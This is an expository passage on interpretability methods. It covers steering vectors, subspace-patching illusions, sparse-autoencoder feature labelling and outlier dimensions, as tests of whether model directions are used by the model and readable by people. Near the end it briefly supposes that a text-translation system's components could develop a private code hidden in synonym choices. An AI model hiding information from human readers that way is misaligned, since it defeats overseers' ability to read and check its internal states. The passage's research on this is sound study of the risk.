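KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. S is 1 if the shifted "cat" gives the same next-word probabilities as "cats", 0 if the shift leaves it equally far from "cats", and negative if the shift moves it further away. For example, suppose the only possible next words are "is" and "are". "Are" has a probability of 10% after "cat", 90% after "cats" and 80% after the shifted "cat". The divergence from "cats" is 0.04 for the shifted "cat" and 1.76 for the original, so S is 0.98.

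The same shift would also bring "cat" closer to "dogs", because both plurals take "are". The experimenter should therefore compute S again with other words from the second group as the target. A shift along the plural axis can't remove the difference between cats and dogs, so the score should be clearly higher for the true partner. If it isn't, the model is responding to a gap rather than a regular step. (Reshuffling the pairs before computing d would not work as a control, since it leaves the average offset unchanged.)

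The other controls are shifts of the same length along directions of equal variance. Leaving both words of the pair out of the predicted words is also sensible, because in models with a single table the shift might raise the score of "cats" directly. Pairs whose words the model already treats almost identically should be dropped, since the denominator of S would be close to zero.

Reif and colleagues ran something close to the first half of this test. They added average offsets to word vectors and prompted the model to repeat the word. Their test shows that the model can treat the shifted vector as the partner word, but not that it uses the offset when it continues an ordinary sentence.

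Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, gave six models prompts with five example pairs, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a question. They took the 30 directions along which the hidden states varied most and predicted the answer's coordinate on each from the coordinates of the question word and the separator between question and answer. For the three best-predicted directions, the fit explained 65% to 99% of the variance, depending on the model and task, but only 1% or 2% when they shuffled the answers. Shuffling also breaks up anything else a question and its answer share, such as their position in the prompt, so the relation itself may not explain the whole difference.

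Lee and Vijayan then perturbed the last separator in five layers, by the same amount along either the three best-predicted directions or the three worst-predicted ones. The table shows the share of prompts for which the answer changed.

| Model | Person–sport, best / worst | Country–capital, best / worst | Product–company, best / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 100% / 10% | 100% / 25% | 100% / 16% |
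| GPT-NeoX 20B | 100% / 9% | 96% / 8% | 100% / 18% |
| GPT-J 6B | 98% / 12% | 99% / 1% | 100% / 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70% / 2% | 72% / 0% | 9% / 6% |

The models depend much more on the best-predicted directions, except in Gemma's product–company task. But the perturbations were equal in size, which does not mean the directions had equal variance. The experiment also counted any changed answer, even a nonsensical one, whereas the partner test counts only a change to a particular alternative.

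### The subspace-patching illusion

Swapping values along a direction can change the output in the expected way even if the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so the output normally comes entirely from the third.

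The network's hidden state is (1, 0, 1) when the input is 1 and (5, 0, 5) when the input is 5. If we run the network on 1 and replace the coordinate along the direction halfway between the first two axes with the coordinate from the run on 5, the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced the third number. The swap has turned a difference in the first number, which the network ignores, into a change in the second, which is normally 0 but affects the output when it changes.

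Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used unfinished sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go somewhere together and John then hands something over. The next word should be "Mary", the name that the sentence has not repeated. Predicting it requires information about which name came first. To find a direction carrying this information, they used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping along it changes the output as desired. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, also uses it. They ran one search in the MLP of a middle layer, where earlier work had found no significant contribution to the task, and another in the full hidden state after that layer.

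The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. At 100% the preference disappears, and above 100% it reverses.

| What the swap replaced | In the MLP | In the full hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinate along the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

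In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the part of the direction that cannot reach the output is removed, and swapping the entire activation has no useful effect. In the full hidden state, all three swaps give similar results. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so a successful swap along a trained direction can reflect how the direction was trained more than how the model works.

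Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for the illusion also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the third number is the right place to intervene, but only part of that direction lies along (0, 2, 1), the only direction that affects the output. When Wu and colleagues keep just that part and swap along it, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the right direction loses 80% of its effect.

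That figure depends on leaving the part at its shortened length. Scaling the part back up to length 1 makes the swap give 5 again, but the misleading direction also gives 5 when treated the same way. The test can't separate the two directions because the tiny network is too simple. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the network's hidden state exchanges the roles of the right and misleading directions. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix numbers from different components.

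The other objections concern the experiments. The MLP swap changed the model's actual answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Their own direction in the full hidden state changed it about 70% of the time. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that three components with such an effect would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, which trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. That criticism seems right, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which tested on new names and sentence templates.

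The two groups mostly disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word. They agree that the direction in the full hidden state is good and that the one in the MLP does not show where the model normally stores the information. An axis built from word pairs is less prone to the problem because nobody trained it to change the output. It is still worth checking that the coordinate varies on ordinary text, that later components read it, and that swapping the whole vector has a similar effect.

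Removing a direction can go wrong in the same way. A reader of Mack and Turner's *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) described a direction b that varies a lot but has no effect, and a direction d that is normally absent. If the hidden state is x·b, removing the direction (b − d)/√2 leaves (x/2)b + (x/2)d. This adds d, so if later layers respond to d, the output changes even though the model was using neither b nor d.

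### When steering fails and when it succeeds too easily

A direction that steers poorly may still matter to the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering on 36 kinds of assistant behaviour in the chat version of Llama 2 7B. For each behaviour, Braun averaged the differences in hidden states between answers that showed it and answers that did not, then added the average to the hidden states during new runs. Steering worked on average for many behaviours, but its effect varied a lot between inputs, and for some behaviours it was unreliable.

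Steering was more reliable when the two sets of hidden states were well separated along the average direction, and when the individual differences pointed in nearly that same direction. The OCS measures something close to this agreement in direction, so a high OCS is a reason to expect that an axis will steer well. Braun concludes that steering fails where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a failed steering test should count against the direction rather than the whole distinction.

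Braun also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a 2024 post, reports a more extreme case in a small Qwen chat model with 2,048-dimensional hidden states. The post starts with a vector that makes the model answer in code, then describes training more than 800 others with the same effect, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

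The model probably does not normally use 800 separate directions for writing code. The original vector had length 7, and the later ones were much longer. Some of them did not change the model's usual answer when the author scaled them down to length 7. Averaging the first 20 also removed the effect. The author considers two explanations, redundant storage and artificial vectors unlike anything the model normally produces, and finds neither fully convincing. Whatever the explanation, steering with a long vector cannot identify the direction a model uses. A better test keeps the shift within the range that the coordinate covers on ordinary text, as the partner test does if d is the average offset between real words.

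### Starting from the effect

All these tests begin with a candidate direction. One can also search for directions that have a large effect on later layers, with no concept in mind, and look at what they do afterwards. Mack and Turner add a vector θ of fixed length R to the hidden states at an early layer, typically the eighth, and use gradient ascent to maximize the change in a later layer:

maximize Σₜ ‖Zₜ(θ) − Zₜ(0)‖² subject to ‖θ‖ = R

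Zₜ(θ) is the later hidden state at position t with the vector added, and Zₜ(0) is the same state without it. The full objective has two more settings that control how it combines positions and prompts. If R is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. In between, many trained vectors produce fluent but different text. Random vectors of the same length mostly cause slight rephrasings or no change.

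Mack and Turner used a single prompt to train 32 perpendicular vectors on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Most of the vectors only rephrased the model's usual reply, and the post describes four as interesting. One of these moved the conversation into the video game Minecraft. The steered model recommended raw fish when asked how to tame a cat, and it gave similar answers about wolves and diamonds, so the effect wasn't limited to the training prompt.

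Later methods search much faster. *Deep Causal Transcoding*, a successor from the same project, trains 512 vectors on a 7-billion-parameter model in about 30 seconds. It searches across many layers at once because the effects of random directions fade with depth, so a direction that still has an effect ten layers later is more likely to matter. *Power Steering* replaces the optimization with the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how tiny changes at one layer affect another. Its leading singular vectors are the directions with the largest effect, and finding them for a pair of layers takes about as much computation as 15 runs of the model. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, by Ayyub and Strand, reports that in tests on Qwen3-14B, vectors from this method and from Mack and Turner's steered more strongly than vectors built from contrasting examples.

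These searches find directions that can influence the model, but those directions may not normally do so. *Power Steering* includes a check for this. One of its vectors raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on simple arithmetic from 6% to 90% by making the model work step by step. Without steering, the component of the model's activations along this vector was 3.68 times as large as along random unit vectors on similar arithmetic prompts, and 0.60 times as large on word problems without mathematics. Random unit vectors are too weak a control because activations vary little along them, but that alone would not explain why the component was so much smaller on the other prompts.

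Researchers have described only a minority of the directions found this way. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* trained 20 small add-ons to a Qwen model, each of which pushed the model's answers away from its usual ones, and tried to reduce each add-on to a single vector. This gave interpretable vectors in five cases, and three of these steered cleanly, towards asking follow-up questions, preaching or showing empathy. *Power Steering* gives no such count, but reports that a large change in the output probabilities sometimes produced only different formatting, or one nonsensical word followed by an ordinary answer.

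The other 15 add-ons and 28 of Mack and Turner's vectors are not yet candidates for machine-only axes. The study of add-ons had a language model summarize how the answers changed, then compared the summaries for each add-on with those for its vector. An effect that this model could not describe would therefore tend to score badly, even if a single vector reproduced it perfectly. The 28 vectors mostly changed the wording, and nobody appears to have checked whether they do so consistently across thousands of prompts. People could easily dismiss a consistent change in wording as rephrasing if they could not describe it.

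## Testing whether people can read a direction

The last of the four tests is whether people can read the direction, meaning that they can use a description of it to predict where new words fall along it. A plausible label is not enough, because people and language models can find one for almost any list of words.

### What counts as a description

A description of a direction can be a single word, a phrase, or a newly coined word with a definition. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, but English speakers can follow the distinction from the phrase "lighter blue".

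Pierucci and colleagues also argue that some properties of a model must be impossible to describe. Finite descriptions can be numbered one by one, but an idealized space with real-number coordinates has more possible properties than anyone could number. The argument is correct, but it doesn't help much in the search for a machine-only axis. Real models store numbers with limited precision, and whether they use any of the indescribable properties is an empirical question. Any single direction in Llama 2's token table also has a finite description, its 4,096 coordinates, but this doesn't make it readable, because nobody can look at a new word and use the coordinates to work out where it falls.

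Readable directions differ in what their descriptions refer to.

| Grade | What the description refers to | Example | How to check it on new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | What the words mean | Kind or cruel | Ask people |
| Spelling or form | Letters, length, capitals, inflection | Contains "coff" | Write a short program |
| Statistic or function | How often or where a word occurs, or what the model does with it | Common or rare | Count words in text, or measure the effect on the output |
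| None found | | | Every description tried predicts no better than chance |

Only a direction in the last row could be a machine-only axis. Someone who looks only for meanings will mistakenly put many spelling and frequency directions there, so it makes sense to run the quick checks before asking anyone to guess a meaning.

Suppose someone proposes "edible" as the description of an axis. To test it, an experimenter draws 200 words that nobody looked at while writing the description, arranges them in 100 pairs, and asks a reader which word in each pair lies further along the axis. Guessing gives 50 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 65 right answers would be three standard deviations above chance.

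The test has to use new words because a direction can perfectly fit the words used to find it and still mean nothing. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, used people's ratings of things such as animals by danger and clothes by wealth, mostly with 50 items per category. They looked for the direction in each embedding space that best reproduced the ratings, and always found a perfect fit, even after they shuffled the ratings among the words. A direction in their 300-dimensional GloVe vectors has 300 adjustable numbers, which is enough to match any 50 ratings exactly.

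On pairs that included a held-out word, the fitted directions in GloVe got the order right 54% of the time, compared with 49% for random scores. Directions built from a few antonym pairs, such as "safe" and "dangerous", got 64%, and a combination of antonyms and ratings got 80%. Word frequency also matters as a baseline, because a description that does no better than frequency may only reflect frequency. Ranking words by frequency alone got 58% for these properties. For word complexity, it got 65%, compared with 74% for antonym directions.

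### Human ratings as a yardstick

Before we call a direction unreadable, we need to know how well the test works on directions that people can certainly read. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) provide this positive control in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, using a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. For each of 28 scales, they took ten pairs of antonyms from the token tables of Gemma 3 models and averaged the differences between the two embeddings in each pair. They then measured the cosine between the resulting direction and the embedding of each of 301 rated words.

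Correlations between the cosines and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. If both sets of values follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that the cosines put a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of word pairs in the same order as the ratings. That gives 60% for the weakest scales and 75% for the strongest, about the range that Erk and Apidianaki found for antonym directions. Part of the disagreement comes from noise in the ratings, since an average of only 24 people rated each word on each scale.

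So even directions that people designed give modest scores. A description of an unknown axis that puts 60% of new pairs in the right order does about as well as the weakest of these scales, so it would be wrong to call that axis unreadable. The 28 scales are also a favourable selection from the 40 in the survey. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped scales that overlapped with others, had ratings that varied too much, or had too few antonym pairs.

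The 28 directions overlap a great deal. Three combined dimensions account for 40–55% of the variation in where words fall on them, compared with about 11% if the 28 scales were unrelated. Decades of surveys have found three similar dimensions in people's ratings: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. The first and third dimensions in Gemma roughly match those from the surveys, but the second is closer to what Kozlowski and colleagues call "vibrancy", which runs from words like "plain" and "slow" to words like "spicy" and "fiery".

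The theory did not predict the vibrancy dimension, but people could read it as soon as they saw the words. This is weak evidence about whether unreadable dimensions exist, because the analysis could only return combinations of 28 scales that people had chosen.

Because directions can overlap, a label can pass a test by describing a neighbouring direction. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to associate winter with kindness. Across all pairs of scales, such side effects grew with the cosine between the two directions. A good test therefore compares a label with labels for neighbouring directions as well as with chance.

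Whitening makes chance alignments less of a problem, but it also lowered the correlations with human ratings by about 20% on average. A search of a whitened table therefore needs a positive control measured in the same table, because the correlations for ordinary human concepts in an unwhitened table would set too high a threshold.

### Directions from independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions without word pairs or labels. It first whitens the vectors, which makes their coordinates uncorrelated, and then rotates the space to make the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. Independence is the stronger condition because it means that knowing one coordinate doesn't help predict anything about another. Uncorrelated coordinates can still be related, for example if both tend to be large in magnitude for the same words.

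In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) applied ICA to GloVe vectors and looked at the words with the highest values on each axis. One axis had "guns", "rifles", "rifle", "gun" and "caliber" at the top, and another had "canada", "ontario", "canadian", "quebec" and "manitoba". They compared these with the axes from principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the perpendicular directions with the most variance. A typical PCA axis had "ji-won", "four-axle", "efimov", "frodingham" and "tae" at the top.

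The whitened PCA axes and the ICA axes differ only by a rotation, so they describe the same space. The cosine between "ultraviolet" and "light" is 0.485 in both. With ICA, one axis about the spectrum contributes 0.296 of that, while with PCA many axes each contribute a little. An axis can therefore look like nonsense because it mixes several readable ones.

The word-intrusion test measures how well the top words of an axis belong together. Originally, a person saw the top five words plus one that didn't belong, such as "payment" among words about guns, and tried to pick out the intruder. A random guess is right one time in six. Yamagiwa and colleagues instead computed a score that is higher for more coherent groups. The median was 0.86 for PCA and 1.19 for ICA. When they scaled every word's vector to the same length, both medians rose, to 1.06 and 1.40.

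Computed versions of the test usually compare the intruder's distance from the top words with the distances among the top words in the vector space. This makes them unsuitable for finding machine-only axes. If a model grouped five words for a reason that no person could see, the words would still be close together and the intruder far away. The axis would get a high score even though human judges would fail to find the intruder. A computed score far above the human score would therefore be a good sign of an unreadable axis.

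Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran ICA separately on hidden states from BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and a small Pythia model, and matched the axes by correlation. Over 100 axes had a counterpart in all four models and in GloVe, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also note that an axis's top words don't always reveal its meaning. An axis whose top words make no sense to anyone would be a much better candidate for one that models use and people cannot read if several models shared it.

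### Sparse autoencoders and automated explanations

ICA can return at most as many axes as the space has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders have no such limit, because their learned list of directions can be much longer. They approximate each hidden state h as follows:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the learned directions, and the z's are their strengths, which are never negative and mostly zero. An encoder computes the strengths by multiplying h by a matrix, adding a constant and setting small results to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions so that the sum is close to h and uses few directions. A feature is a direction together with the rule for when it is active.

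A dictionary may hold tens of thousands or even a million features, far too many for people to label, so researchers have language models write the descriptions and test them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out one procedure:

1. Measure the feature on every token in 50,000 short text fragments, and rescale the values to between 0 and 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest values and ask for an explanation of when the feature is active.
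3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the values on five other high fragments and five random ones.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real values.

This is known as simulation scoring. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that need less compute. In detection, a language model reads the description and predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model reads texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

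All three methods apply the definition of readability given above, with a language model in place of the human reader. This is reasonable as long as the descriptions are in ordinary language. The scores are easy to inflate, though. If the texts that don't activate the feature are chosen at random, the description "drinks" will pass a test for a feature that responds only to coffee.

The test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is stricter. Two language models write descriptions of features and judge each other's, using different articles for the writing and the judging. The examples cover the whole range of activation instead of only the top, and some of the texts that don't activate the feature activate another one with a similar direction. The test also compares 100 random features with the 100 whose removal does the most damage. This comparison is particularly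 useful for Uno's question because it measures readability on features the model is known to depend on.

### How much the explanations leave out

The share of features that resist explanation depends on the cutoff. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), explanations had a median accuracy of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, so half the features scored lower. Guessing would usually give about 0.5 on these tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.90 for 200 random features of a dictionary trained on Gemma-2-2B.

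Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of a million for the same model and kept 2,061. Of these, 1,347 had an explanation score of at least 0.9, and the other 35% scored lower. They had already removed features that were rarely active or that stopped responding when the surrounding text was cut short. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour simple features, so the share scoring below 0.9 could be higher in the whole dictionary.

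Explanations also cover only what the dictionary captures. The best dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues describe for Gemma-2-2B reproduced 85% of the variance in the hidden states. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the missing 15% equals the variance of about 350 average directions. Much of it may come from small errors in the strengths of readable features, but some could come from whole directions that the dictionary missed.

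Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true directions. They made each 100-dimensional vector by adding about 20 directions from a list of 3,200 random ones, some of which appeared much more often than others. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder on these vectors. All four captured 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%.

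The recovered directions were mostly the most common ones. In this set-up, the most common 7–9% of directions account for 50–60% of all activity, so a dictionary can capture much of the variance while missing nearly all the rare ones. A machine-only axis that mattered only in unusual contexts would probably be missed.

The features a dictionary contains can depend on the training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. The runs shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found much more agreement among 96 runs on GPT-2 with 16,384 features each. On average, a feature had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in about 75% of the other runs.

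The two figures don't conflict, because they come from different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules. The 75% figure is an average. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. A feature that has no explanation and appears in only one run is very weak evidence for a machine-only axis.

### Readable features in random networks

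Good explanations for most features do not establish that a model mostly uses human concepts, because features from untrained models can be explained about as well. Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting hidden states, and had a language model explain 100 features from each autoencoder. For the larger models, the explanations often scored about as well as those for the trained versions. Scores dropped to near chance only when each token received a new random vector every time it occurred.

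Features in a random network are probably easy to explain because the network preserves much of its input. If "river" always starts from the same vector, its hidden states remain recognizable after many random layers, and a feature that responds to "river" is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Explanation scores don't measure this difference, so a high score shows that people can describe what activates a feature but doesn't show that the model has learned a concept.

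Korznikov and colleagues found something similar on a trained model by restricting the autoencoder. They started each direction at random and required its cosine similarity to that starting direction to stay at or above 0.8. Explanations of the resulting features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same type. The restricted features also worked about as well for changing one fact about a city without changing others.

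This control is weaker than it sounds, because a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, which leaves plenty of room for learning. In a stricter version, what activates each feature was set almost entirely at random and kept fixed, so training could change only the threshold and the output direction. About 30% of those features had an explanation score above 0.7, which suggests that random directions are quite often readable to some degree, though far less often than learned ones.

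### Labels that fail on new text

Human judges make similar mistakes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT's last layer. For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora questions were all about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about events on particular dates, and those from novels were about people taking documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie out of pockets or bags.

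To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. The annotators did not know which type they were looking at.

| Set of ten sentences | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
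| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The annotators saw patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to similar sentences clustering in BERT's space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to come from the same small region, so they have something in common even if no property changes steadily along the direction. Each set of texts also occupies its own region, which is why the pattern changed between sets. The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four sets.

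The illusion makes unreadable axes hard to find. If even random directions appear readable, someone who judges directions by their top examples will find hardly any unreadable ones, however many exist. The remedy is to test the label across the direction's whole range and on other kinds of text. For a token table, that means testing other kinds of words, since a direction that orders animals by size may not order furniture that way.

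In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked the labels of public sparse autoencoder features for Llama 3.1 8B. Some labels fit well. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and increasing it made the model write about coffee. Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin", because it detected the token "coff". When the researchers suppressed this feature and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket".

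The labels also distinguished poorly between similar features. One layer had five features with coffee in their labels. Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture. Only two of the five features responded more strongly to their own words than the other four features did. Another feature was labelled as being about climate change but was active on 97% of all tokens. Features active this often probably have a routine function unrelated to any topic.

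Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate problems, so the examples don't show how often labels fail. Tian and colleagues come closer to a rate for one kind of failure. For each feature, they had a language model write ten new texts similar to those that activated it, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Of the 1,347 features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts. Human judges confirmed that the new texts were similar, rating 79% of those that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

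A feature is only partly readable if people can describe what usually activates it but not why other texts that look the same to them don't. The boundary might depend on a distinction that people don't notice. It could also be a known side effect of training, in which a feature for mathematics doesn't activate on algebra because a narrower algebra feature activates instead.

### Failed labels on readable directions

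People may be able to read a direction even when its label is wrong. "References to coffee" is the wrong description of the "coff" feature, for example, but "contains the token 'coff'" predicts its behaviour accurately. So the feature tracks spelling rather than meaning, and people can still read it. Suppressing the feature helped to identify the right description, because the effect on "coffin" confirmed what the activations had suggested.

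A feature sometimes gets a low explanation score because the explainer described it poorly. Tian and colleagues' test of new texts needs no description, because the language model works directly from examples. When they looked at features that passed this test but had low explanation scores, most appeared readable, and the low scores came mainly from noise in the automatic scoring. Such features would otherwise seem to be ideal candidates for a machine-only axis, since the model can continue a pattern that nobody has managed to describe. Adding the automatic descriptions to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some of the descriptions were too general.

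The direction itself may also be slightly off. Erk and Apidianaki built a direction for speed from antonyms, and it put pairs of sports in the right order only 46% of the time. Someone who found that direction in a search and tested the label "speed" on sports would have rejected the label. After Erk and Apidianaki adjusted the direction using ratings of some of the sports, it correctly ordered 78% of pairs involving the others.

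The direction may instead be a mixture, like the PCA axes in GloVe. Gerasimov and colleagues give evidence that this happens in sparse autoencoders. Features that rarely reappeared in another run were individually unpredictable, but together they occupied much the same part of the space each time. If two true directions lie in a plane, two runs may produce different pairs of axes for that plane, and both pairs may blend the true directions. In artificial data they built to check this, the autoencoders found the right subspace but not the individual directions within it.

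Most of these unstable features were understandable, too. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable features, and were more often about capitals and punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable features, to make up for their being active less often, still raised the model's prediction error much less than removing stable ones did.

Before calling a direction unreadable, one should look at the other directions in the same subspace. If a rotation makes all of them readable, the original direction was only a blend of readable ones. But there are many possible rotations, and someone who tries enough of them will find one that looks readable on the words already seen. The labels for the rotated directions therefore have to fit new words too, like any other label.

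### Translating hidden states into text

Recent systems try to put whole hidden states into words instead of labelling one feature at a time. Pierucci and colleagues describe two of them. One is the Jacobian Lens, which looks for patterns in a hidden state that make particular words more likely to appear later in the model's output. Its developers call the part of the model's activity that can influence this output the J-space. The patterns are promising for reading because they come with words attached. But activity outside the J-space may also be readable. A feature that tracks spelling or position in a sentence may never lead to any particular word, even if people can describe it easily.

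Natural Language Autoencoders replace the sparse list of features with ordinary text. One part of the system turns a hidden state into a description, and another tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. The difference between the original and rebuilt vectors shows how much was lost. This difference measures the unexplained share more directly than an explanation score does, because it covers the whole hidden state, including whatever a feature dictionary would miss.

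It is unclear whether either system has reduced the unexplained share in a way that matters for machine-only axes. An overall reconstruction score mostly reflects the directions with the most variance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an average direction holds about 0.02% of the variance, so a description could lose it entirely and barely change the score. The two parts of the system could also develop a private code during training, in which the choice between synonyms carries information that no human reader would notice.

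Testing one direction at a time can address both problems. An experimenter could take a direction r that the model is known to use, translate several thousand hidden states into text and back, and correlate each state's coordinate along r before and after. A different model would then paraphrase the descriptions, and the experimenter would repeat the measurement. If the correlation stays high after paraphrasing, ordinary language can express the coordinate, and someone should be able to find out which words do so. If the correlation is lost for r but stays high for other directions of similar variance, r is a far better candidate for an axis that only models can read than a feature that merely has a low explanation score.

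## Directions that do routine work without carrying word meaning

Language models depend heavily on some directions that don't correspond to any idea. Researchers found several of them because a few very large numbers in the hidden states made it hard to store models in fewer bits. Removing these directions can ruin a model, so they are natural candidates for axes that only models can read. Showing that people can't read them is harder than showing that models use them.

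### Coordinates that favour common words

The simplest cases are single coordinates. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) gave each of eight models 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words and examined the models' final hidden states, which have 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates depending on the model. They called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median value over the passages was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer.

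They then set the outlier dimensions to zero and checked how often the model's first choice was the actual next token. They also did the reverse, setting all the other dimensions to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them | Different tokens predicted, intact | Different tokens without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
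| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

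In the first five models, the outlier dimensions raise the scores of very common tokens. Without them, the models predict a wider variety of words. With only the outlier dimensions, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

This push towards common words is nearly constant. Even where Pythia predicted "States", the outlier dimensions added about 5 to the score of "the", which multiplies its odds by roughly 150 against a word that gets no boost. "States" still scored higher because the other 5,084 coordinates outweighed the boost.

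Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1%, but this is a weak control because random coordinates hold much smaller values. If the push from the outlier dimensions is as constant as it looks, replacing each outlier coordinate with its average instead of zero might do little harm. The behaviour of the outlier dimensions on their own is better evidence of what they do than the drop in accuracy.

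Unlike most of the directions below, the outlier dimensions separate words. Macocco and colleagues found that many outlier coordinates in the unembedding matrix correlate with token frequency, while ordinary coordinates mostly don't. A search through word pairs could therefore find a gap between common and rare tokens, which people could interpret using word counts.

Models seem to have several ways of favouring common words, because these are safe guesses. Early in its training, Pythia predicted words like "the" and "and" too often before it had more than one outlier dimension. A few thousand steps later, many outlier dimensions appeared and took over favouring these words. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons (individual numbers inside an MLP) in smaller models that shift every token's score in proportion to the logarithm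 of its frequency. One of these neurons lowers the scores of common words when more active, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them even more often than their frequency warrants.

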